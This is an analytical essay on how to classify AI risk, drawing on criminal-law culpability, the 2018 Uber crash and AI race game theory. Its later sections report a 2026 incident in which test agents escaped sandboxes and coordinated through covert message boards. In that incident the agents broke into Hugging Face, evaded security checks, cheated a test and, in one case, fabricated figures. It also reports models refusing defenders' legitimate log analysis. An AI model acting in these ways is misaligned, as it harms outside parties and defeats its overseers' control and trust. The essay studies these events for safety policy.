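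Now suppose other companies had published warnings about the flaw, and any competent developer would have tested for it. The managers never read the warnings and suspected nothing. They were negligent if their failure to notice the danger was a "gross deviation" from the care a reasonable person would take.

The managers were reckless if they read the warnings and saw occasional overdoses in test results, but released the update to meet a contract deadline and hoped that doctors would catch the errors. Under the Code, a reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, which is a stricter test than knowingly taking a chance of harm. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation to save a dying patient knowingly takes such a chance but is not reckless, because the risk is justified.

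Suppose instead that the tests showed overdoses for nearly every patient with weak kidneys, and that doctors almost never overruled the system. The managers realised that deaths were practically certain, though they did not want any. Under the Code, they caused the deaths knowingly. English lawyers call this oblique intent.

Acting purposely is the top level of the ladder. However much the managers knew, they would not reach it unless they wanted the patients to die. Oxford University Press' *Guidance on answering questions in the book* gives the example of a man who puts peanut oil on his enemy's toothbrush, hoping that she is allergic. He intends to kill her even if he thinks the plan will probably fail.

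English judges found it hard to decide where recklessness ends and intention begins. In the 1970s, three of them upheld the same murder conviction by three different tests: that the defendant had foreseen serious harm as highly probable, as probable, or as a serious risk. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reviewed this history in *Regina v. Woollin* (1998). A father had lost his temper and thrown his baby son onto a hard surface, killing him. Prosecutors accepted that he had not wanted to injure the child seriously, but the trial judge told the jury they could still find intention if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords reduced the conviction to manslaughter because that phrase had "blurred the line between intention and recklessness". For murder, the father would have had to see serious injury as virtually certain. Even that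 foresight may be only evidence of intention, not intention itself, according to a Court of Appeal ruling described in Oxford University Press' *Chapter 3 Interactive key cases*.

When Byrnes described an AGI that kills everyone against its makers' wishes, Krueger objected that "a known side-effect is not an accident". This objection is strongest when the developers are nearly certain of the harm. But a developer who sees a 10 percent chance of catastrophe is far from certain, and so are most of the people Krueger described, who accept some risk for a large benefit. If the risk is unjustifiable, the legal term for them is "reckless". Developers who never looked for the danger may be negligent.

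### What the ladder adds

If accident risk covers all harm from behaviour that developers and users did not intend, the unforeseeable, negligent and reckless versions of the hospital case are all accidents. Only the version in which the managers want the patients to die is clearly misuse. The version with near-certain deaths is hard to classify, because the managers knew how the system would behave and released it anyway.

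The flaw is the same in every version, so an engineer repairing the dosing system can reasonably treat them alike, but a regulator trying to prevent the next disaster has to tell them apart. More research might reveal a flaw nobody has seen before, and compulsory testing would help with negligent managers. Testing alone would not stop reckless managers, who had already seen the results. Someone outside the company would need the power to block the release or impose a penalty larger than the contract was worth.

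The Code also places its main dividing line between negligence and recklessness. When the definition of a crime does not specify a state of mind, recklessness is enough for guilt and negligence is not. This default rule groups a reckless company with one that meant to kill, whereas the division between accident and misuse groups it with a blameless one.

The ladder was made for individuals, but knowledge in a company is often scattered. A tester may have seen the overdoses while the manager who approved the release had not. The Code treats a corporation as a "person" where relevant. It also makes deliberate ignorance less useful as a defence. Managers who thought there was very probably a flaw and cancelled the test to avoid confirming it count as knowing about the flaw, unless they actually believed it did not exist.

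A 2024 post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law's blog points out that AI agents do not have intentions as humans do, so a company might escape liability by using them if the law required intention. The post calls AI programs "risky agents without intent" and recommends standards for the people and companies that design, deploy and use them.

### Bob's business

A case that Katja Grace published more than two years before Krueger's post is hard to classify even with the ladder. *Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) defines the categories by whose wishes a disaster fulfils. In misuse, the people involved wanted the bad outcome. In misalignment, the AI wanted it and its creators did not. In an accident, nobody in power wanted it and it happened through error.

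She then imagined a businessman, Bob, who is deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy. His business will thrive if he buys it and struggle if he doesn't. Many other companies are buying such systems, which slowly gather resources and influence. The systems' only real goal is for certain businesses to succeed, at least on paper. Bob suspects that they will control everything within several hundred years. He buys one anyway, much as business owners buy petrol vehicles even if they expect climate change to be a catastrophe in the distant future. In the end, the systems spend all the resources in the universe on thriving 21st-century businesses, and the future is worthless to everyone else.

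This disaster could fit all three of Grace's categories. It looks like misuse because people like Bob chose it knowingly, and like misalignment because the outcome satisfies the AI systems' strange values. The systems' makers, or legislators, may also have left the decision to Bob by accident. Grace concluded that Bob and the AI had chosen the outcome together, at the expense of the rest of the world. She considered this a natural way for an economy to destroy the future, not a rare exception.

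The claim of misuse is weaker if misuse means deliberately using AI to do harm, because Bob only wants a successful business. He may not be reckless either. He knows about the danger, but recklessness under the Code depends on what will result from his own conduct. If he refused to buy the system, other owners would still buy theirs and the future would be about as bad. That makes the risk structural, a category Grace did not discuss. But incentives alone would not have ruined the future, since the same purchases might have been harmless if the systems' aims had matched people's. Engineers could have prevented the disaster by giving the systems different aims, and legislators by keeping such systems off the market.

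## Competitive pressure that leads to careless deployment

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Zwetsloot and Dafoe blamed the crash partly on commercial pressure, nine months before the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) finished its investigation. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) supports part of their account but corrects two important details.

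### What the investigators found

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. Over the next four seconds the software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people who cross the road away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was walking into the car's path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

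By then, the car could have avoided Herzberg only by braking harder than Uber allowed. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, so that the software could check for a false alarm and the human operator could take over. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that would prevent the collision, not if it would just make it less severe. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

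Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that the car detected Herzberg early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. They said engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The NTSB later found that the car had also detected something early without identifying it as a person or predicting where she was going.

Uber gave investigators technical reasons for its braking decisions. It delayed its own system's braking because false alarms could cause unnecessary and extreme manoeuvres. It switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking system during self-driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands over the other's.

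Zwetsloot and Dafoe were probably right that a working emergency brake would have helped. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and the car's factory braking system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. But a British research centre re-created the crash with a dummy on a closed course, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal.

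### The evidence for competitive pressure

The claim about competition comes mostly from Business Insider, which interviewed seven current and former employees in 2018 and read internal emails. Employees said that Uber's self-driving unit was far behind its rivals, and that its managers, who feared the new chief executive would close it, wanted to impress him with a smooth ride. In November 2017 a planning document set a limit of one "bad experience" per ride for a big demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency.

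The engineers gave safety as the reason in their email. They thought a sudden manoeuvre could endanger other drivers, and they relied on the operator to deal with real threats. The timing suggests commercial pressure, but the email supports the technical explanation, and both explanations may be true.

The evidence is stronger for Uber's decision to remove one of the two people in each test car. Until autumn 2017, one watched the road while the other recorded problems. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. It told the NTSB that this change let it put more test cars on the road. According to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*, a pair of drivers could now log twice as many miles. Developers treated miles as a measure of progress. Some of Uber's employees earned bonuses for reaching milestones quickly, though Uber said only a few people had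 received them.

The unit also had silos of its own. It trained operators to watch for jaywalkers, but its engineers had not designed the software to expect them. One engineer told Business Insider that a team might not know that another team had disabled a feature, or that a feature had failed a track test.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the collision. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight. The board's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions at Uber, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). The NTSB did not list competition among the causes, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe would have traced them beyond Uber to the market in which it competed.

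The vice chairman added a statement that the crash "was not an accident", because it was predictable and avoidable. He used "accident" in the same narrow sense as Krueger, although the label "Accident Report" on the document's cover uses the word more broadly.

### Who could have prevented the crash

| Kind of cause | What went wrong | Who could have acted |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The software did not expect pedestrians away from crosswalks and ignored Herzberg's earlier positions | Uber's engineers |
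| Technical | Uber's system delayed hard braking, and Volvo's emergency brake was off | Engineers at Uber and Volvo |
| Managerial | The operator watched her phone, and supervisors rarely checked the cameras | The operator and her supervisors |
| Managerial | One person did the work of two, and the unit had no safety division or formal safety plan | Uber's executives |
| Regulatory | Arizona let companies test cars without submitting a safety plan | Arizona's government and the federal road safety regulator |
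| Competitive | Managers wanted to catch up with rivals and save the unit, and some staff earned bonuses for speed | Uber's executives, for deadlines and bonuses; regulators, for the pressure from rivals |

Uber could have addressed most of these causes on its own, and it did so after the crash. It hired experienced safety managers, put a second person back in each car and worked with Volvo to make the two braking systems compatible. In Uber's simulation, the revised software began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented the crash.

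The crash is a weaker example of structural risk than Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggested, because Herzberg would probably have lived if Uber alone had been more careful. Competition may still help explain why Uber was careless. While its cars were off the road, Google's Waymo and General Motors kept testing, so a company that stopped to fix its problems could expect to fall further behind.

Responsibility for the danger was also unclear, though not because of the categories of accident, misuse and structure. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for vehicles, while the states regulate drivers. The National Transportation Safety Board pointed out that when software does the driving, it may not be obvious who controls the car. NHTSA asked developers for voluntary safety reports and did not evaluate them. By late 2019, 16 developers had submitted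 one, although 62 had permits to test in California.

Arizona required no application from companies that kept an operator in the car. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that state bodies told investigators they had collected no safety information from developers. The NTSB had the expertise to see what was wrong but could only make recommendations. Nobody in Arizona was responsible for managing the risk, although California had already shown that a state could require permits.

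### A race between two developers

An invented example shows how competition could make even well-run companies careless. Two developers race to release a new AI system, and the winner receives a prize worth 100. The winner's system has a 2 percent chance of causing a serious accident if the company was careful and a 10 percent chance if it was hasty. An accident costs each company 100, perhaps because customers lose trust in the whole industry. Two equally careful companies each have a 50 percent chance of winning, but a hasty company beats a careful one 80 percent of the time.

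If both companies are careful, each expects 50 from the prize and loses 2 to accidents, which leaves 48. If only one is hasty, it expects 80 from the prize and its rival expects 20. The chance of an accident is then 8.4 percent, because the hasty company wins four races in five with a 10 percent risk, and the careful one wins the rest with a 2 percent risk. Each company's expected accident loss is 8.4, which leaves the hasty one with 71.6 and the careful one with 11.6. If both are hasty, each expects 50 from the prize and loses 10 to accidents, which leaves 40.

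| | Company B is careful | Company B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A is careful** | 48 each | A: 11.6, B: 71.6 |
| **Company A is hasty** | A: 71.6, B: 11.6 | 40 each |

Each company does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. Rushing yields 71.6 instead of 48 against a careful rival, and 40 instead of 11.6 against a hasty one. Both companies therefore rush and end up with 40 each. If both had been careful, each would have had 48, and an accident would have been one-fifth as likely. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

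Better engineering makes accidents less likely, but companies still have reason to rush. Suppose researchers halve a hasty winner's accident rate to 5 percent. Each company then gets 45 if both are hasty, and a hasty company gets 75.6 against a careful rival. The temptation to rush is slightly stronger because haste has become safer.

A larger loss from an accident can change the choice. Suppose each company loses L if an accident happens. A careful company with a careful rival expects 50 − 0.02L, and would expect 80 − 0.084L if it became hasty. Once 0.064L reaches 30, which happens when L is about 469, neither company gains by being the first to abandon care.

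But rushing by both companies also remains stable until the cost of an accident reaches 1,875. If a company expects its rival to rush, being careful lowers the chance of an accident only from 10 to 8.4 percent and reduces the company's expected prize by 30 points. At costs between 469 and 1,875, a company might rush only because it does not trust its rival to be careful.

These payoffs include only the companies' own losses. Harm to bystanders affects the companies' choices only if the companies care about it, or if courts, customers or regulators penalize them for it.

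### What published models assume

The best-known model of such a race is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each team has some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, but if there is a disaster, every team gets a payoff of 0.

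Suppose two teams know that their capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5. Each values its own success at 1 and its rival's at 0, so it considers losing as bad as a disaster. The weaker team has nothing to lose, so it takes no precautions. The stronger team can stay ahead only if its safety is no higher than 0.3, the size of its lead in capability. At that level, the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If each team instead valued the other's success at 0.7, the weaker team would gain nothing by cutting safety to overtake the leader, which could then take every precaution.

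Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams, greater hostility between them and, more surprisingly, knowledge of the teams' capabilities can all increase the danger. A company that discloses its progress could therefore make a race more dangerous, though disclosing its precautions might reduce distrust. Their model has no threshold like 469 because they fixed the payoff from disaster at 0. The teams' caution depends instead on how much they prefer winning to losing.

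*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result. In its model, the winner gains a sizeable advantage, a catastrophe would harm everyone, and the players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. Both companies in the invented race would likewise keep rushing if the accident rate were 10 percent whenever at least one of them rushed, because a careful company with a hasty rival would give up its chance of the prize without reducing the risk of an accident.

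The incentive to take care depends heavily on who bears the loss from an accident. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that the risk falls only on developers who ignore safety. If only the winner bore the loss in the invented race, mutual care would become stable once that loss reached about 429. From about 652, each company would do better by taking care whatever its rival did. That threshold is 1,875 when both companies bear the loss.

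Some researchers doubt that developers or countries face a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that advocates of racing may overestimate its benefits, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If company B always copied company A, A would be choosing between 48 if both were careful and 40 if both were careless, so it would be careful. This works only if B can observe A's choice in time to respond. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could even drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

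### What developers did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). The new policy closely resembles the result in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. The change is good evidence that competition affects safety commitments, though it does not show that Anthropic released anything carelessly.

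In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators without waiting for other companies to do the same. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

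Companies in a prisoner's dilemma would call for a slower pace, since each would accept one if the others did. But leading companies might also do this to hold back competitors, so these calls are weak evidence of such a dilemma. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

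Other companies also slowed down without an agreement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training in August and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

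OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

The pauses are evidence against the claim that competition leaves developers no choice but to rush. But most were brief or partial, and several followed incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July. An incident can convince a company that haste is more dangerous than it thought. In the invented race, with the loss from an accident still set at 100, mutual care becomes stable if a hasty winner's accident rate is about 40 percent instead of 10. Companies that learn from incidents may act too late if the first serious accident is a catastrophe. OpenAI's shelved release is more encouraging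 because the company acted on a test result.

### Whether regulation and markets are enough

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that competing at the expense of safety is an old problem with well-understood remedies. They noted that companies in meatpacking, mining, steamboats and early aviation also cut corners to compete. Customers could not easily judge how safe a product was, and companies could leave other people to bear the cost of accidents. Once regulation made companies bear those costs, these races to cut corners ended. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected races in AI to differ by industry, and recommended regulation for each industry.

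Narayanan and Kapoor used self-driving cars as an example of markets and regulators rewarding safety. Waymo was cautious and became the leader. Its more aggressive rival, Cruise, lost its licence in California and later shut down. Uber sold its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that poor safety had contributed to both failures.

Waymo's success shows that a company can compete without rushing, but Uber suffered commercially only after one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, yet 20 months later the state still let other companies test as Uber had.

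The invented race suggests why checks before release can work better than punishment afterwards. A company gains 23.6 by being hasty if its rival is careful, and 28.4 if its rival is hasty too. If a regulator could always detect haste before release, a fine of 29 would make care the better choice either way. Penalties imposed only after an accident have to be many times larger, because most hasty companies never have an accident. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, so even a very large penalty may not deter it from risking a catastrophe.

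Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that their remedy works less well in some industries. Investigators can usually trace the harm from a car crash to a product, but researchers still dispute what harm social media has done, and regulators have been slow to act. The essay also excludes military AI, where a regulator in one country cannot fine another country's army for deploying systems too quickly.

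### What each profession can contribute

Machine learning researchers can make systems less likely to fail, which reduces the danger even if everyone still rushes. To change the incentive to rush, they would have to make careful development nearly as fast as hasty development. If a hasty company won only 53 percent of races against a careful one, instead of 80 percent, a company would do better by being careful, whatever its rival did. Researchers can also design tests that show whether a company took enough care, though tests alone do not stop reckless managers.

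Competition lawyers have to decide which agreements between rivals are legal. If AI companies agree to slow down, they may reduce accidents, but they may also be forming a cartel. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that defence. Competition authorities could tell AI companies in advance which safety agreements they would allow, but they would need technical advice to judge whether a delay was necessary. They also face a dilemma because having fewer rivals might reduce the pressure to rush but would bring the industry closer to monopoly, which is itself a structural risk.

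Specialists in international relations study how to reach agreements when no authority stands above the parties. Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted that countries had done this before, in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. They thought an agreement on AI would require a shared definition of the problem, consensus on where to draw lines, technical means to monitor compliance and credible punishment for violations. Diplomats could negotiate the punishment but would depend on engineers for the monitoring.

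Suppose the two companies in the hypothetical race are in different countries. Researchers could design a test that distinguishes careful systems from rushed ones, but the companies could ignore it as long as rushing gave them an advantage. If competition authorities allowed it, the companies could agree to pass the test before any release, but each would still worry that the other might cheat. Their governments could promise to punish cheating, but they would need the test and access to both companies to detect it.

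## Misaligned systems that act as adversaries

A misaligned AI system may keep trying to get past a safeguard that blocks its goal until it succeeds. Uber's software, by contrast, failed to recognise Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian but did not look for ways to defeat its own brakes. Nobody intends the harm such a misaligned system causes, so by the usual definition it is an accident, but the people defending against it face an opponent.

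Neither the older methods for preventing accidents nor those for stopping attackers suit such a system on their own.

### Fault rates and worst cases

Safety engineers usually estimate how often something will go wrong. As Qi and colleagues explain, this works because accidental faults stay fairly stable over time. With enough data, engineers can find the common faults and estimate how likely they are, though a rare one may still surprise them. But attackers keep changing their methods and look for the weakest point, so past failures are a poor guide to the next attack. Security specialists therefore plan for the worst case. A failure that happens by chance once in a million times may happen every time if an attacker controls what triggers it.

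Suppose each action an AI system takes has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a dangerous fault, and the system takes 100,000 independent actions. The chance that none of them triggers the fault is 0.999999^100,000, or about 90.5 percent, so the chance that at least one does is about 9.5 percent.

Suppose that exactly one of a million possible commands triggers the fault, and the system is searching for it. If it tries commands at random without repeating any, 100,000 attempts give it a 10 percent chance of finding the fault, barely more than the earlier figure of 9.5 percent. But if it learns enough from each failure to rule out half of the remaining commands, it needs only about 20 attempts. Real searches fall between these extremes, and the better the system learns, the more the 9.5 percent figure understates the risk.

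Searching also weakens layers of protection. Suppose two independent safeguards each fail one time in a thousand. An accident requires both to fail at once, which happens one time in a million. A system that can work on one safeguard until it gets through, and then start on the other, needs about 2,000 attempts on average.

Worst-case planning treats the attacker's motives as fixed. That makes sense for a bank, which cannot retrain the people who rob it, but a developer can retrain its own model or change the model's instructions and tools. Engineers can therefore measure and reduce how often the model attacks its safeguards.

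### An adversary without a human attacker

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), explicitly compared a misaligned system to an opponent. It used the same four groups as *Risk Areas* (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) and named a main driver for each. For misuse the driver is that "the user is an adversary", and for misalignment it is that "the AI is an adversary". Mistakes have no adversary, and Shah and colleagues expected ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well on an AI system's mistakes as on human ones.

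One proposal for dealing with misalignment is that developers should train the system not to pursue the wrong goals, and also limit the harm it can do if the training fails. The second defence borrows from computer security and treats the AI system as an "untrusted insider", like an employee who has a key to the building but may be working against the company.

Their definition requires only that the system knows its developer did not intend the harm, not that it acts with malice, as the word "adversary" might suggest. They interpret this knowledge very broadly, so misalignment includes a learned bias that works like an instinct, and harm that the system makes no attempt to hide.

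Shah and colleagues also warned that their risk categories overlap. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle a copy of itself out of the company, which would be both misalignment and misuse. They expected defences from both areas to still be useful, but left defences needed only for such combinations to future work. This is the kind of gap to expect if the argument about silos is right, although here the people who drew the categories pointed it out themselves.

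### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test measured how well models could exploit flaws in software. The agents worked in "sandboxes", isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet and, in most cases, away from one another.

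Agents that were stuck on their tasks found a way to leave messages for each other on a shared internal service. Some then got onto the internet and searched for solutions. They found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed, combined them with previously unknown flaws in the platform, and ran their own code on dozens of its servers. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the break-in took place on 11–13 July and the agents downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced its involvement on 21 July.

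The agents were supposed to work independently, but the messages let them share discoveries and pool their computing power. The 9.5 percent calculation assumes that actions do not affect one another, but here one agent's discovery became available to every agent that found the message board.

OpenAI found that the agents were mainly trying to pass the test by cheating. Most already had the right answer, but some had read that the test also checked how an agent found it, and they told others. The agents kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy this check, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include it, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

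OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The danger was concentrated where legitimate attempts kept failing, which an average failure rate for the whole test would not have shown.

The attack looked like a crime to Hugging Face, which reported it to law enforcement before knowing who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The agents had still tried to avoid detection. In an independent investigation, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research found that the agents evaded automated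 security checks at both companies but put less effort into avoiding humans, The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reported.

Whether the agents were misaligned in Google DeepMind's sense depends on whether they knew they were exceeding their task. OpenAI published extracts from their reasoning, the text a model produces while it works on a problem. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then gave finding the solution as a reason to continue. A second hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO", which it took as authorisation. Such text may not fully reflect what drives a model's behaviour, but these extracts make it difficult to see the agents' actions as simple mistakes.

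Other agents refused to take part. One described the activity as "clearly unethical", and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. "Adversary" therefore describes what Hugging Face faced as a whole better than it describes each individual agent. A security team that plans for a single determined attacker would not expect some of the agents involved to sabotage the attack.

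### Repairing the hole and leaving the behaviour

The trouble had started two months earlier, on 8 May, when an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried to break through to the internet and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file, and the message board grew from that note. Late in May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and getting online without permission.

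On 27 June, a cybersecurity alarm led responders to a test whose agents were using the shared service as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' heavy use crashed the service. OpenAI's security team removed exposed credentials, blocked the weak points it knew about and later rebuilt the service, which incidentally wiped the message board. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way onto the internet and built a new board.

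Closing the security holes was a reasonable response to a break-in, but the agents still tended to look for new ones. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more often as the run went on, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised messages between agents had also increased. Anyone tracking how often agents did these things would have had a warning that a list of repaired holes could not provide.

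After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during the same test. It found that the instructions and surrounding software from its public products could make this more than 100 times rarer. No defender could achieve that with a human burglar, so safety engineering can clearly help. But the remaining risk may still be too high. If the rate fell from 10 percent of runs to 0.1 percent, there would still be a 63 percent chance that at least one agent attacked in 1,000 independent runs, and one is enough if it can tell the others how, so the sandbox would still have to withstand a determined opponent.

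OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. An internal team had seen agents using the message board in May, but the board and its significance "were not apparent to the leaders" who ran the July response. This looks like a silo between people who study models' behaviour and people who protect networks.

The June alarm complicates that explanation. The responders who investigated it as a security alert also identified the message board. Their knowledge apparently did not reach the leaders of the next response a week later, so information was being lost within incident response as well as between professions. OpenAI described the people who noticed the problem in May only as "an internal team", so their profession is unclear.

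OpenAI's remedies concern authority as much as expertise. It promised clearer rules on which teams must respond and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Automated alerts now go to both researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule might have helped more in June than better contact between departments, because the staff on call already knew roughly what the agents were doing.

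### From security incident to misalignment

OpenAI (2026) first announced the event on 21 July under the heading "Security" and called it a "security incident". It later wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had at first understood the event "primarily as a security issue", because the agents had compromised a whole platform, but had since come to understand that the models were resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

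Both descriptions are true, since one covers what happened to Hugging Face and the other why it happened. The change was also more gradual than this account suggests, because OpenAI had already analysed the misalignment in detail in its 26 August report.

The label still affects what investigators look for. Someone searching for break-ins might ignore an agent that fills a public website with notes to other agents, because the site let anyone write on it, while someone searching for misaligned behaviour would count it. OpenAI's wider review covered both kinds of case, including what it called "agent spam", posts that outside websites may have to clean up. By 25 September it had notified dozens of organisations, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*.

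Many of these cases were much milder than the attack on Hugging Face. WVIA's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026) reported, for example, that agents had read public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission websites, and that OpenAI found no sign that the agents had compromised the sites. The research lab Transluce found that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried a rudimentary hack on a Department of Education website and failed.

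### Misuse safeguards that got in the defenders' way

Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of the attack with two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and an older Opus model, but both refused because the records contained real attack commands, according to Tom's Hardware. It then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which anyone can download and run. Platformer reported that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's models in its defence either, and blamed the Trump administration for making developers limit what their models could do in cybersecurity.

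The refusals show how a measure against one category of risk can interfere with the response to another. A safeguard against misuse relies on a guess about whether a person with attack code is an attacker. Suspicion is usually reasonable, but a victim has the same code. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products, while the defenders were using models whose safeguards were on.

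It is uncertain how much harm the refusals did. Hugging Face found another model and contained the attack, and the refusals concerned the analysis of records, so they may have done little more than delay its response. A victim without the skill to run an open-weight model itself might have fared worse.

The episode is also not a reason to remove the safeguards, since the next person with a file full of attack commands may be a criminal. Shah and colleagues list the more selective measure of reserving dangerous abilities for vetted users and uses. A security team could then get help with material that a model refuses to handle for a stranger. But the team would have to get approval before it was attacked, and the developer would have to consider defenders when designing a measure against misuse.

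### Whether to blame the model or its developer

Some critics objected to accounts that blamed the model. SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reported the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel as saying that the companies' framing seemed to suggest the model was to blame. The computer scientist Cal Newport argued that no agent had gone "rogue". He said OpenAI had set these systems up to get around restrictions and hack into servers, and that the real problem was OpenAI's "sloppiness". Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* took nearly the opposite view, calling the incident a textbook case of an AI system trying to succeed at its task in ways its creators did not intend.

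OpenAI's own account gives the critics a good deal of support. It had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out high-risk cyber activity, to measure the models' full capabilities. That is a sound reason, since a test with the filters on would partly measure the filters. But OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning and raise an alarm, and it did not run them on these tests. An alarm does not make a model less capable, so the need for an accurate measurement does not explain why the monitors were missing.

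OpenAI estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring methods with hindsight. Even so, people chose the safeguards, kept the June test running and restarted testing in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them.

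Newport's explanation is less convincing for two incidents outside the hacking tests, in which nobody had set up the system to hack anything. The agent that tried to reach the internet on 8 May was supposed to be completing a spreadsheet. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a model that had to find earnings figures. It searched for exposed access keys and used them without permission, and when it still could not get the figures, it made them up.

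The incident resembles the hypothetical disaster that required both a flawed system and a hurried company. Models without the tendency to break out would have been safe in a poorly supervised sandbox unless something else went wrong. Better supervision would probably have caught the models OpenAI had. Engineers and regulators do not need to choose between misalignment and human carelessness as the cause.

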